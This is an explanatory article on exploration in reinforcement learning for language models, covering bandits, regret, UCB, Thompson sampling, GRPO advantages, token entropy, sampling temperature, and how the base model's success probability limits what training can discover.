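# Exploration by language-model agents with pretrained priors and token-level actions

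## What is the exploration problem in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts on an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, and it learns what an action yields only by taking it. Exploration means trying actions of uncertain value to learn which are best, and exploitation means taking the action that already looks best. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the difficulty of choosing between them to the fact that each decision both earns reward now and produces the data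 used for later decisions.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting with an exploration problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with different and unknown payouts. There are K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. It does not learn what rewards the other arms would have given. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that picks one headline for each visitor and observes only whether the visitor clicked on that headline.

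The usual yardstick is regret, the reward an agent gives up by not playing the best arm from the start. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, and aₜ is the arm the agent picks in round t, then

R(T) = T · μ(best arm) − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

A good algorithm's regret should at least grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing reward because it never learns enough about which actions are best.

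The greedy rule fails the test. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 is better, with an expected reward of 0.75. But with probability 1/4, its first reward is 0, and the learner then picks arm 1 because its average is higher. Arm 1 gives 0.5 again, which changes neither average, so the learner picks arm 1 in every later round. Its expected reward is then 0.25 lower per round than if it picked arm 2, and it never makes the further draws from arm 2 that could correct the mistake.

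The example comes from Foster and Rakhlin, who give the chance of getting stuck as 1/4, counting only an unlucky first draw. A learner that starts well on arm 2 can still get stuck if later low rewards pull that arm's average below 0.5. If ties go to arm 2, the total chance is 1/3. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) use the term "suffix failure" in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* for a run in which the learner never chooses the best arm again after some early round. They found such runs in language models as well.

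Greedy choice can succeed when the learner knows in advance how rewards are structured. For example, a learner that knew arm 2's average reward was above 0.5 would not drop it after a single 0. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact condition under which such knowledge is enough for greedy choice to succeed in the long run. When that condition holds, almost any algorithm succeeds, so clever exploration adds little.

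### Three remedies

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. The learner picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks greedily. In the two-arm example, it will eventually try arm 2 again. But it also keeps picking bad arms unless ε shrinks. Foster and Rakhlin show that when ε is tuned to the number of rounds, regret grows roughly as K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how epsilon-greedy wastes trials. A learner has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400, and action 3 five times with two. Action 3 could still be the best, while action 2 almost certainly isn't, yet epsilon-greedy gives both the same number of random trials. With more actions, a larger share of these trials goes to ones that the data have already ruled out.

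The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, directs the effort by counting. It scores each arm by

UCB(a) = average reward of a so far + √(2 ln T / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has picked arm a, and then picks the arm with the highest score. The second term measures how far the average could plausibly lie below the truth. An arm can therefore score high because it has paid well or because the learner hardly knows it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that either is a good reason to pick it. If the arm turns out to be poor, its count rises, the bonus shrinks and the rule moves on. Take the unlucky start from before, with T = 1,000. After one draw each, arm 1 scores 4.22 and arm 2 scores 3.72, so the learner picks arm 1. That brings the score of arm 1 down to 3.13, and in round four the learner is back on arm 2. Regret under UCB grows roughly as √(KT). Leaving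 constants and logarithms aside, over a million rounds with few arms that is a matter of thousands where epsilon-greedy loses tens of thousands.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, reaches a similar result through probability. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over how good each arm might be, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the update is simple. The belief about each arm is a beta distribution with two parameters, and each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. The learner then draws one plausible success rate per arm from these beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best under its current beliefs. In an example from Russo and colleagues, these probabilities are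 about 0.82 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and 0.18 for action 3, so all the exploration goes to action 3, which could still prove better than action 1.

### Many decisions in a row

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, an action affects the situations the agent faces later. A move in a game, for example, changes which moves are possible next. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode is one pass from a starting state to the end, over H steps.

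Random exploration can go from wasteful to hopeless when a task has several steps. The textbook case is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the agent moves along a chain of states and chooses between two actions at each. One action leads to the next state and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain, so exactly one sequence of H actions earns it. An agent that chooses uniformly at random picks the right action with probability 1/2 at each step, so it completes the sequence with probability 1/2^H per episode. For H = 20, it succeeds once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

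Epsilon-greedy does not help, because before the first success the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another. For example, if Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action in each state, starts with all its estimates at zero, an episode without reward leaves them at zero. Failed attempts therefore do not make later ones more likely to succeed.

An agent that directs its exploration avoids this problem because it learns from attempts that earn no reward. It treats every untried action as if it might lead to the reward, and it raises its value estimates for the earlier states that lead to those actions. In the lock, such an agent repeats the steps it knows are safe until it reaches a state with an untried action, then tries that action. If the lock always behaves the same way, each failed episode rules out one wrong action at one step. There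 are 20 wrong actions, so the agent opens the lock by the 21st episode at the latest. For the general case, Foster and Rakhlin show that the regret of optimistic algorithms grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of states, the number of actions and H.

The lock is a worst case for random exploration. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies properties of decision processes under which it needs only a moderate number of samples, and suggests that these properties partly explain its success on common benchmarks. The 21-episode solution depends on the agent recognising states it has visited and noticing where it went wrong. A polynomial bound in the number of states also helps little when there are too many states to visit, as there are in text.

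### A language model as the policy

A language model is already a policy, because it takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how text generation maps onto reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode is one complete response. The reward is usually zero until the end, when the whole response receives a score. All the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, unless the model is working with a tool, a game or a person whose replies also enter the text.

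*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same process can also be treated as a contextual bandit, because the score is given to the whole response. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before it chooses. Here the prompt is that information and each possible response is an arm, so there are too many arms for any learner to try each one even once.

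Pretraining makes the problem approachable. Developers first train the model on huge collections of text to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretrained prior is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs before any reinforcement learning on the task. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, and the prior gives these almost no probability. Most of the probability goes to outputs that are fluent and on the subject, and some of those are right. The model that a run of reinforcement learning starts from is called the base model. Clay and colleagues stress that the run does not have to discover good behaviour from nothing.

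A pretrained prior differs from the prior in Thompson sampling, which is a belief about how good each arm is and whose width represents the learner's uncertainty. A pretrained prior gives the probability that an output comes next. That probability can reflect how common the output is in human writing rather than how good it is, so an excellent output can be unlikely. A next-token probability also lacks a count like the n(a) in the UCB formula, which would distinguish an option the learner has tested and found poor from one it has never tested.

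A language model can explore in context or during training. In-context exploration is exploration by a model with fixed weights that sees its past actions and rewards in the prompt. In a bandit task, for example, the experimenter lists the arms chosen so far and their rewards, asks for the next choice, and adds the outcome to the list. The model loses what it learned once the prompt is gone. Training-time exploration is the variety of responses that the model samples while reinforcement learning changes its weights. Here the model typically answers each prompt without seeing its other attempts. A model that explores well in one way may not explore well in the other. It might reason well about an untested arm in its prompt but, in training, write the same solution to a problem eight times.

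### One step of training

Much current training of this kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the procedure. For one problem the current model samples a group of G responses. The checking program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which expresses how much better the response did than the average of its group:

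Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two out of eight responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, even if the token had no effect on the outcome. The update then makes the tokens of correct responses more probable and those of wrong responses less probable. Two mechanisms keep the step small. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set proportion away from its old value, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model, usually the one at the start.

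The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO does not need this network because it compares each response with the others in its group. But if all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) observes that this happens when problems are too easy or too hard, and also when the model's responses become too alike. If all eight responses are wrong, the model gets no reward and learns nothing, as with the combination lock.

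If only one response in eight is correct, however, it gets an advantage of +2.65. This figure is larger mostly because of division by a smaller standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the division as a bias, because it favours questions on which nearly all the model's responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Leaving it out removes the bias but gives less weight to hard questions on which a few responses succeed, and an exploring learner arguably has the most to gain from those questions.

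### Two measures of variety

How much a model explores in training depends on how varied its samples are. Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of its next-token distribution. At one position in the text it is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and one averages this over the positions in sampled responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, one that is evenly split between two tokens has 0.69 nats, and an even split among four gives 1.39. When entropy falls to near zero during reinforcement learning, which researchers call entropy collapse, the samples for a prompt become nearly identical and the group comparison has little left to compare. High entropy is a weaker sign than it looks, though. A model that hesitates between "so" and "thus" in every line has some entropy and only one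 idea.

The other measure looks at results. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One could sample k answers to each problem and count, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

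1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct answer and the estimate is 0.5. The formula with the binomials is right on average. Chen and colleagues show that using the observed success rate of 1/4 to compute 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44 is biased, and the result is too low on average.

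Pass@k can be much higher for large k than for small k. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested on 164 hand-written programming problems, solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature also changed with k. A low temperature sharpens a model's next-token distribution, and a high one flattens it. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. This is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration applied to sampling text. The likeliest answer is the best choice for a single try, but varied answers are more useful when the model has many tries. Pass@k assumes that something, such as a set of tests, can pick out the correct answer among the k samples, so a high score at large k doesn't mean the model would usually be right if asked once.

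### What a prior might change

Classical theory assumes a learner that starts out knowing little. Foster and Rakhlin expect exploration to remain a fundamental capability for systems that build on pretrained models, but write that "it may take a form quite different from the one studied classically". For language-model agents, the question is which of three effects a pretrained prior has, and under what conditions. The prior could remove the need to search, because if the base model already gives the right sequence a fair probability, a handful of samples will contain it and training only has to make it more frequent. It could also change what needs to be explored, from single tokens to whole strategies or the choice of which problems to train on. Finally, it could misdirect the search. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a plausible wrong answer will sample that answer repeatedly,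 and may do worse than a learner without a prior.

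## Why can a language model not explore by choosing tokens at random?

When a language model writes an answer, each token is one action, and the reward usually comes only after the last one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences and 10^10,000 responses of 2,000 tokens. Random choice was already hopeless in the 20-step combination lock, which had only about 10^6 sequences.

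Reinforcement learning was developed on much smaller problems. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, compare text with Hopper and Walker, standard tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. In those tasks, the agent sets three to six numbers per step, for at most about a thousand steps. Random exploration also depends on how many of the available actions make sense. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that an Atari player has about 10 actions, and that random ones often lead to valid new situations, so the player can find a reward by chance. A language model has about 150,000 actions, and very few of them continue the text sensibly.

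The pretrained prior rules out most token sequences but still leaves a very large number. Suppose it left two plausible tokens at one position in five and only one at every other position. A 2,000-token response would then have 400 two-way choices, which gives 2^400, or about 10^120, possible texts. Many of them would differ only in wording.

### Token, turn or whole response

The token is not the only possible unit of action. Take an agent that repairs a program in 20 turns of 500 tokens each, where a turn is one message or command, followed by a reply from the environment. One can describe the same episode in three ways:

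| Unit of action | Actions per episode | Options per action | Credit for the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 10,000 | 10^5 | Divided among 10,000 choices, most of which hardly matter |
| Turn | 20 | 10^2,500 | Divided among 20 choices, with a reply after each that may show progress |
| Whole response | 1 | 10^50,000 | Nothing to divide, and no sign of which part helped |

When each token is an action, the horizon is longer than in most game-playing systems. Clay and colleagues put a conversation of several turns at more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known successes of classical reinforcement learning. GRPO removes this horizon by treating the whole response as one action, but it then gives a decisive step and a filler word equal credit.

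Training can assign credit to individual tokens even when the agent chooses between whole actions. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) treats each action as a sequence of tokens, estimates a value for each token, and proves that this is consistent with optimising whole actions.

The tree has 10^50,000 complete outputs in every row of the table, whatever the unit, but the unit determines where a designer can add variation. Epsilon-greedy over turns makes sense only if the model writes the exploratory turn, because 500 random tokens would be gibberish. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) includes such a method as a baseline for Battleship and Minesweeper. With probability ε, the method prompts the model to propose an exploratory move. ε starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.22 after five steps and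 reaches zero by the twentieth.

### One random token in a thousand

Now suppose a developer applies epsilon-greedy to single tokens, so that at each step a uniformly random token replaces the model's own choice with probability ε. A response of T tokens then stays undisturbed with probability

(1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.1%, a response of 2,000 tokens contains two random tokens on average, and 13.5% of responses contain none. With ε = 1%, the average is 20, and only about two responses in a billion contain none. This fraction depends almost entirely on the product of ε and the response length, so it is about the same for 20,000 tokens at 0.1% as for 2,000 tokens at 1%.

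Choosing tokens uniformly at random rarely gives the learner a sensible alternative to try. If ten tokens would make sense at a given point, a uniform draw picks one of them once in 10,000 tries. At ε = 0.1%, that happens once in about 5,000 responses. The other draws insert nonsense, such as a fragment of a surname in the middle of an equation. Ordinary sampling, which draws each token with the model's own probability, can already reach the ten sensible tokens. In a bandit task, by contrast, every randomly chosen arm is a valid action.

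The formula counts only undisturbed responses, but a model can recover from some slips and still succeed. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, replaced the start of a model's output with random tokens and tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point. The branching factor jumped after the random tokens and fell again as the model kept writing. The random tokens made the model less certain for a while, which is different from giving it a new line of thought.

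Training experiments with an entropy bonus show a similar problem. The bonus is a term in the training objective that rewards a spread-out next-token distribution. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains that the bonus pushes all tokens towards equal probability, which is a poor target when only a few tokens in a very large vocabulary are good.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with different bonus strengths and limits on response length. On competition mathematics, a mild bonus helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every strength was harmful at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation with a target value, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12%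 without a bonus to almost zero. In the main comparison, a milder bonus changed accuracy on each task by less than a point, up or down.

Random token choice has worked better in other settings. *From Language to Programs* (2017) used epsilon-greedy beam search to train models that wrote programs. The models were not pretrained, so they had little fluency to damage. Beam search also keeps several partial programs at once, so one odd token does not ruin them all.

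### Where the uncertainty sits

Epsilon-greedy picks a random token with the same probability at every position, but a pretrained model is far more certain at some positions than at others. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions. At just over half of them, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, meaning the model was nearly certain of the next token. Only 20% had more than 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often open a new step of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy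 tokens forking tokens.

They then gave the two groups separate sampling temperatures. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the text into nonsense. In training, they updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.5% on the 2024 AIME after this training, compared with 55.8% after training on all tokens. The 8-billion model gained only half a point on average over six benchmarks. Training only on the other 80% made results much worse.

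The prior also largely determines where these forks are. After 1,360 training steps, about 87% of the positions where the 14-billion-parameter model was most uncertain were the same as in the base model.

Later work supports the general picture but weakens the link between entropy and decisions:

- *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens that plan the solution have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens do any planning. The rest mostly vary the phrasing or a calculation.
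- *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model wavers between "company" and "company's". Its alternative test swaps the token, lets the model finish the answer several times and checks whether the outcome changes.
- *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds the same two groups of words as Wang and colleagues, but notes that some low-entropy tokens are confident mistakes. A method that explores only where the model hesitates would leave those alone.
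- *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones, so high entropy can also mean that the model is lost.

The training gain is uneven too. In tests by Huang, Lu and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating only on forking tokens raised the mathematics score by 0.12 points and lowered the Countdown score by 1.3. This could be because the method needs a large model. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with plain GRPO, using only fresh samples from the current model. The method gained 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-32B but less than 0.1 on Qwen3-14B, although Wang and colleagues had found a three-point gain at that size.

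### Rare words that change direction

Entropy is calculated over all the possible next tokens at a position, so it can be low even where a rare token is important. Suppose a model continues with "so" 97% of the time and with "wait" 3% of the time. The entropy is only 0.13 nats, far below the threshold for a forking token. Yet "wait" may lead the model to check its work and find an error. If each response has 20 such positions, "wait" appears at least once in 46% of responses, which is often enough for the model to learn from it during training.

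Huang, Xu and colleagues studied what happens during training to exploratory words such as "but", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which they call reasoning sparks. At the start of training on Qwen3-14B, many of the least probable 1% of sampled tokens were these words, while the 1% with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical terms and formatting characters. GRPO then gradually removed the improbable uses of these words, because they occur often in failed responses and GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a failed response. "Wait" remained mainly where the model already gave it a high probability, so it no longer started a new line of reasoning.

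An entropy bonus did not help. It also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.6% to 23.3%.

Among improbable tokens, the meaningful ones are on average more probable than the irrelevant ones, and the remedy that Huang, Xu and colleagues propose relies on this difference. Their method filters out any token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token at that position, then protects the remaining improbable tokens when they occur in failed responses. It reached 60.2% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 57.4% for plain GRPO. Training collapsed without the filter, and applying the same protection to the highest-entropy tokens did not help.

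The ablations are good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The size of the gain is less certain, because the scores are each method's best during training and all the tests were in mathematics. A model can also write "wait" and then repeat the same argument.

### What temperature can do

The usual way to vary a model's output is sampling temperature. If z(v) is the model's raw score for token v and τ is the temperature, then

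p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. At τ = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. As τ approaches 0, the likeliest token takes everything, and as τ grows, all tokens become equally likely. Unlike epsilon-greedy, temperature respects the prior's ranking and mostly adds variety where the model already hesitates.

It cannot tell a good alternative from a bad one, however. Suppose a main token has 90% of the probability, a useful alternative has 9.9%, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 0.1% evenly:

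| Temperature | Main token | Useful alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 84.6% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 57.9% | 13.3% | 28.8% |

The probability of the useful alternative peaks at just under 15%, at a temperature of about 1.35, then falls as the unsuitable tokens become more likely. An even tail exaggerates this effect, and many samplers cut off the tail, but accuracy follows a similar pattern. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. For some questions, that peak was at temperature zero. For the others, the model's most likely answer was wrong, so the success rate rose with temperature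 before falling towards zero.

The best temperature differs from question to question, so using several may help. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that spreading a large number of samples over several temperatures solved more problems than using any single temperature, though 12 temperatures took about 12 times the computation. Orly and colleagues worked out the best possible mixture of temperatures, which beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples.

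Temperature also matters in training, and its useful range depends on the model and the task. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports too little exploration at a temperature of 0.6 and too little reward at 1.0. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that 1.2 made training more stable and helped both early and late in a long run. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), higher temperatures improved training on code but risked a runaway rise in entropy.

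### Different words, same method

Sampling at a higher temperature can produce several differently worded versions of the same failing method. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, compared sampling methods on 1,833 programming problems that a small Qwen3 model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Given four samples per problem, the model solved 42 problems with ordinary sampling and 60 at a temperature of 1.5. It solved 155 when asked to lay out a tree of possible approaches first and then write one solution for each of four different paths through the tree.

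The comparison puts ordinary sampling at a disadvantage because it uses only problems on which ordinary sampling had already failed. Comparing the planned approaches with high-temperature sampling is fairer, and they still solved more than twice as many problems. However, they needed one extra call to the model per problem, which is not included in the count of four samples.

The model could therefore use approaches that it rarely chose. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) shows the same thing with logic puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent solution made up 58–72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen evenly. When extra clues ruled out all but one solution, the models found it at least 95% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before.

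The favourite depended heavily on the order of the options in the prompt. Shuffling that order between requests raised the effective share of solutions in use by 26 to 42 percentage points and lowered the share of valid answers by at most 3 points. Shuffling also widened the range of answers more than a modest rise in temperature did, and the higher temperature made answers less reliable in some models.

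## How likely must a success be before training can find it?

Random play opens the 20-step combination lock about once in a million episodes. If a pretrained model's prior gives the right action a probability of 90% at every step, the model opens the lock with probability 0.9^20, or about one attempt in eight, which leaves hardly any exploration problem. If the prior gives the right action only 10% at every step, the model succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, about 100 trillion times less often than random play.

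A prior that is wrong at only one step can make success rare. A model that gives the right action 99% probability at 19 of the 20 steps and 0.1% at the other opens the lock in 0.08% of attempts. Success also becomes rarer as the lock gets longer. With 90% probability on the right action at every step, a model opens a 20-step lock in 12% of attempts but a 200-step lock less than once in a billion. To open the 200-step lock 12% of the time, it would need about 99% at every step.

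Success is easier to find in text than in the lock, because many different responses can reach the same correct answer. Training depends on p, the total probability of all the responses that earn the reward.

### From one response to a group

Each response in a GRPO group of size G fails with probability 1 − p, so if the responses are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains at least one success is therefore

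1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate of one response (p) | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Chance of a success in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (lock, 90% prior) | 64.5% | almost 100% |
| 3.5% | 24.8% | 89.8% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.0001% (lock, random play) | 0.0008% | 0.006% |

GRPO multiplies each response's contribution to the update by its advantage. When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the group adds nothing to the update. The model learns only from groups that contain at least one success and one failure.

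*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that when the success rate p is small, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is about G · p, so doubling a success rate near zero roughly doubles the number of useful groups. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which the model almost never succeeds within one group. On that paper's hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each.

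Larger groups are an obvious remedy. *sGPO* (2026) recommends a group size of about 1/p, which makes exactly one success the most likely result. For a success probability of p = 0.5%, that means 200 responses per problem. A single success in a group of 200 gets an advantage of √199, or 14.1, compared with 2.65 in a group of eight. But 37% of groups of 200 contain no success, and every group of 200 uses as many responses as 25 groups of eight.

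### Changing the starting probability

Clay and colleagues tested the effect of p by changing it directly. They rewarded a model only if its response contained the whole of a particular film line that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They used three versions of each of four Qwen models: the unmodified model, one fine-tuned to produce the line more often, and one fine-tuned to avoid it. They then ran reinforcement learning on every version and measured how often it produced the line in 10,000 samples.

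| Model | Unmodified, before and after training | Probability raised first, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The models that had learned to avoid the line began at 0.00% and stayed there.

Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, made little progress for about 40 training steps and then rose to almost 100%. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.5%, reached only 10%. Clay and colleagues describe that run as a complete failure, but the twentyfold rise suggests the model had begun to learn and might have improved further in a longer run.

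These two models also differ in size and generation, so the gap between them is not due to p alone. Comparing two versions of one model is fairer, and the same Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% when it started at 14%. The largest of the four models was the only one that never produced the line without help, so size did not make up for a missing prior.

A problem from the 2025 AIME asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 3.9% of 128 samples, and training with a reward for the right answer raised this only to 10.2%. A version that started at 26.6% reached 85.9%. Yet Qwen2-7B had started at 3.5% on the film line and learned it almost perfectly, so there is no single value of p above which training works.

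Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a dense one, which also rewards partial progress. For the film line, the reward depended on how many letters would have to change to turn the response into the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% before. For the AIME problem, a larger language model checked each response for five steps of the solution and gave more reward for later steps. The unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, slightly better than the version that had started with a higher probability.

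Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their results support this for starting rates of 0.5% and 4%, but not for zero. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the film line, did not learn it from the dense reward either. The model that had learned to avoid the answer 117 did not recover it, although its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, earns that same reward, so the model may have settled on that mistake. The dense reward also required someone to work out the solution first, and Clay and colleagues tested the model on the single problem it had trained on.

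Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on mathematics tests after training with them on only 100 mathematics problems. When it trained with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, it improved very little on one test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics after training with random rewards on 100 problems, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed.

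Clay and colleagues argue that a model samples its most likely responses most often, so these collect the most rewards by chance and become even more likely. This raises scores if those responses were mostly right to begin with. The explanation is incomplete for an algorithm like GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and so, by chance, penalises a common response as often as it rewards it. Still, the result is a useful warning that scores can rise after reinforcement learning even when the reward has not helped the model find anything.

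### Counting the groups that succeed

The tests on the film line show that p matters, but they don't show how much success a run needs. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They used small models and wrote all the training data themselves, so they knew the prior exactly.

The models played a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck one time in five. In 5% of games the lock has changed, the key never works, and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed as

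0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2^k),

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When only one more try remains, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues pretrained models on 9 million games and varied how often players in those games switched from the key to the hammer in time. At the highest frequency, players switched in one of 23 decisions after two failures. With groups of 4 or 16 attempts, nine of ten training runs then learned to switch. When players switched in one of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to do so. Training even reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

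The game had nine such pairs for testing, each an obstacle and its usual tool. Runs tended to learn to switch on all of the pairs or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

One number, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off, meaning that the model learned to switch on more than half of the pairs. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If qᵢ is the base model's chance of doing so in one attempt at problem i, G is the group size and r is the number of times the run presents each problem, then

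D = Σᵢ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^G).

The expected number of successful groups is the earlier group formula summed over the whole run. Training had an even chance of taking off when this number was about 35, about a one-in-ten chance when it was 10, and a nine-in-ten chance when it was 80.

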